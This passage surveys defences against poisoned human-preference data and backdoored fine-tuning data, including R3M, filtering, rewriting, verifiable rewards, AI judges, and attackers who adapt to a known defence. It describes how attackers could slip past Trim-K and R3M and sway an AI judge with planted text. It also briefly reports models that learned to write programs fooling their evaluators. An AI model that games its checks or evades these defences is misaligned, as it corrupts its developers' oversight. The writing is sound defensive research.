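Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M with a filter that trains a DPO model on all the data, then keeps only the comparisons in which that model scores the rater's choice higher by a set margin. A second model learns from the remaining comparisons, so the process takes twice as much computation as R3M. Compared with no filtering, the filter led to better summaries but worse dialogues. R3M marked 10.8% of the summary comparisons as exceptions but only 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons, so the filter may have discarded good dialogue data when there was little bad data to find.

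R3M's corrections can also be used to detect suspect ratings. Claude 3 agreed with the raters less often on the comparisons that R3M had marked. But this shows only that those labels were unusual, because nobody knew which were lies, mistakes or matters of taste.

Filters like these define what is normal based on the same data that the attacker has changed. If all the ratings on a subject are false, the filter will treat them as normal. When simulated users rewarded manipulation, a filter removed the obvious cases, but the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

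A developer can limit how many votes count from each account without having to judge whether any rating is false. Suppose an attacker needs 200 false votes about deposits. If the developer counts at most five votes per account on any one subject, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. The limit also reduces the influence of sincere users who vote often, though some of their votes still count. It works better when accounts are hard to open, and it requires the developer to record which account cast each vote.

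A developer who pays annotators can assign each comparison to three of them at random and take the majority view. If a tenth of the annotators lie and the rest agree on the right answer, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of comparisons instead of 10%. This triples the cost, and it works less well on questions where honest people disagree.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) address poisoning in the example answers that an assistant learns to imitate. They have a language model rewrite every example before training, rather than trying to find the poisoned ones. For each example, a search program finds similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. The rewriting model receives the example, these texts, and instructions to make the example safe. The assistant learns only from the rewritten version.

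They tested this against five backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence and 30.7% of the time with rewriting. When the rewriting model received no harmless texts as a guide, the attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time. In one timed test, rewriting made the whole process take 38.5% longer. Rewriting didn't lower the models' average scores on seven general benchmarks.

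Rewriting also helped against poisoning without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt trained models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious. One Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training and 72% afterwards. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4%, which is much better but still a serious failure.

This defence would help much less with false votes. If a landlord votes for the worse of two polite and lawful answers, the rewriting model has nothing to remove from either. Rewriting the answers could even create new errors, because every vote would then apply to text that nobody had read. Rewriting might still remove a trigger phrase from a prompt, but Halloran and Bhatt didn't test the defence on preference data.

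### When the unusual ratings are sincere

People who sincerely hold a minority view also give unusual ratings. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students vote to leave out information about the grant and 20% vote to include it. A developer who discards the 20% of votes that differ most from the rest will delete every vote to include the information and conclude that the students are unanimous. The students who most need the grant were already losing the vote, and the remaining data no longer shows that they disagreed.

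A developer can reduce this harm by giving unusual votes less weight instead of deleting them. With λ at 0.6, R3M would mark all of these students' votes as exceptions but still count them. The predicted share of students who want to leave out the information would then rise from 80% to 85%, instead of to 100%.

Trim-K partly avoids the problem because it deletes majority and minority votes alike, regardless of which answer the rater chose. But it deletes comparisons between very different answers, which may matter most to a minority. For example, an answer with information about the grant could differ a great deal from one without it.

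People could also review the marked ratings before deleting them. R3M marked 1.2% of the roughly 170,000 comparisons in the dialogue data set, or about 2,000, which a small team could read. Reviewers with legal training could reject votes for false statements of the law. They would find it harder to judge a vote for a gentler letter, which might come from a landlord's campaign or from a tenant who wants to stay on good terms.

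Distributional preference learning preserves the disagreement among raters so that the developer can see it and ask who disagrees and why. In the Pell Grant case, the developer might learn that the chatbot should ask about family income before deciding what to include. I think this is the safest use of these tools on questions of taste, because the developer treats an unusual rating as a reason to investigate.

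### Answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid false ratings on some tasks by having a program score the answers. In one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For example, if two of eight attempts at a piece of code pass every test, they score 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so training encourages the two that passed and discourages the six that failed.

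Sanderson and colleagues did not attack GRPO because it uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has nothing to falsify at that stage. They noted one exception that other researchers had found. When untrusted computers generate some of the answers used in training, those answers can poison it.

When an assistant advises the tenant, a program could check the statute, the deadline and the sum of the deductions, but little else that makes the advice helpful. A developer who rewarded only those things would not train the assistant to do the rest well. Such checks can also mislead. For example, models rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write programs that fooled human evaluators.

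This approach shifts attacks from votes to the tests and reference answers. An attacker could contribute a faulty test or edit a source that the checking program relies on. But far fewer people can do this than can press thumbs-down, and a developer can usually prove that a test is wrong, which is rarely possible with a vote. Attackers can also still poison the examples that the model imitates before this stage.

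### AI judges with written principles

An AI judge can assess more of what makes an answer helpful, including clarity, tone and balance. The developer writes principles, such as "explain the law accurately and don't favour either side", and a language model uses them to choose between two answers. A landlord's vote has no direct effect on that choice. But the model can't take into account what this tenant wanted unless she has said so. It also has to resolve conflicts between principles, for example when the most accurate explanation is too long to be clear.

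An attacker then has three other targets. One is the wording of the principles. Only a few people normally write these, and others can read and criticise them, so a sentence that favoured landlords would be easier to notice than a thousand scattered votes.

Attacks on the judge's own training are more worrying. If the judge learned from people's ratings, false ratings may have biased it as well. A dishonest rater who supplies 1% of the votes affects only those votes directly, but a biased judge can repeat an error in every comparison on the same subject. Using several judges helps only if they didn't all learn from the same data.

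The assistant's answers can also influence the judge. Training rewards whatever the judge rates highly, including false claims it fails to detect. If the developer trains on a user's conversation, the user might exploit this by including text meant to sway the judge. To catch such errors, the developer would still need people to check some of the judge's decisions, preferably people it has chosen.

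Some of the evidence for other defences already depends on AI judges. Bukharin and colleagues used Claude 3 to judge whether R3M improved a model's answers and whether the labels R3M had flagged looked wrong. If Claude 3 shared a bias with the trained models, R3M could appear more effective than it was.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works well against a fixed attack can fail once the attacker knows about it. Suppose a data set has ten comparisons, and reversing each one would shift the training in the same direction, the first by 10, the second by 9, and so on down to 1. An attacker who can reverse two labels picks the first two, for a total shift of 19, or an average of 1.9 over the ten comparisons. Trim-K with K set to 2 deletes those two comparisons, so an attacker who knows this reverses the next two instead. The total is now 15, but only eight comparisons remain,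 so the average shift is still almost 1.9.

Trim-K works much better if a few comparisons are far more dangerous than the rest. If the first two shifts were 50 and 40, the average would fall from 9 to 1.9. A developer should therefore check how unequal the comparisons are before relying on the method.

R3M has a different gap. With λ at 0.6, it doesn't adjust for a choice if the model gave that choice at least a 40% chance. An attacker can look for questions on which the model is undecided, where a false vote has a strength of 0.5, below the cap of 0.6. The experiment in which ordinary users promoted false claims relied on similar prompts, which could lead the model to either answer, so R3M might do little against that attack.

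The experiments on these defences mostly used attacks that weren't adapted to them. Bukharin and colleagues corrupted labels according to fixed patterns, and Halloran and Bhatt used existing attacks. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, the attacker chose the false labels before any defence was in place. The results therefore show how the defences perform against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

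The mathematical guarantees partly fill this gap. The limits proved by Mandal and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues hold for any false labels within the assumed budget, including those chosen by an attacker who has read their papers. But the guarantees apply to simplified models, and they allow considerable damage when the budget is large. They also fail if the developer underestimates the number of false labels, which nobody can count in advance.

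A developer could test a defence more directly by hiring a team to defeat it. The team would know exactly how the defence works and could submit a fixed number of false ratings to a copy of the training data, see the resulting model, and try again. The developer should also record how many sincere minority votes the defence removes or weakens in each round, to measure the harm to honest raters.
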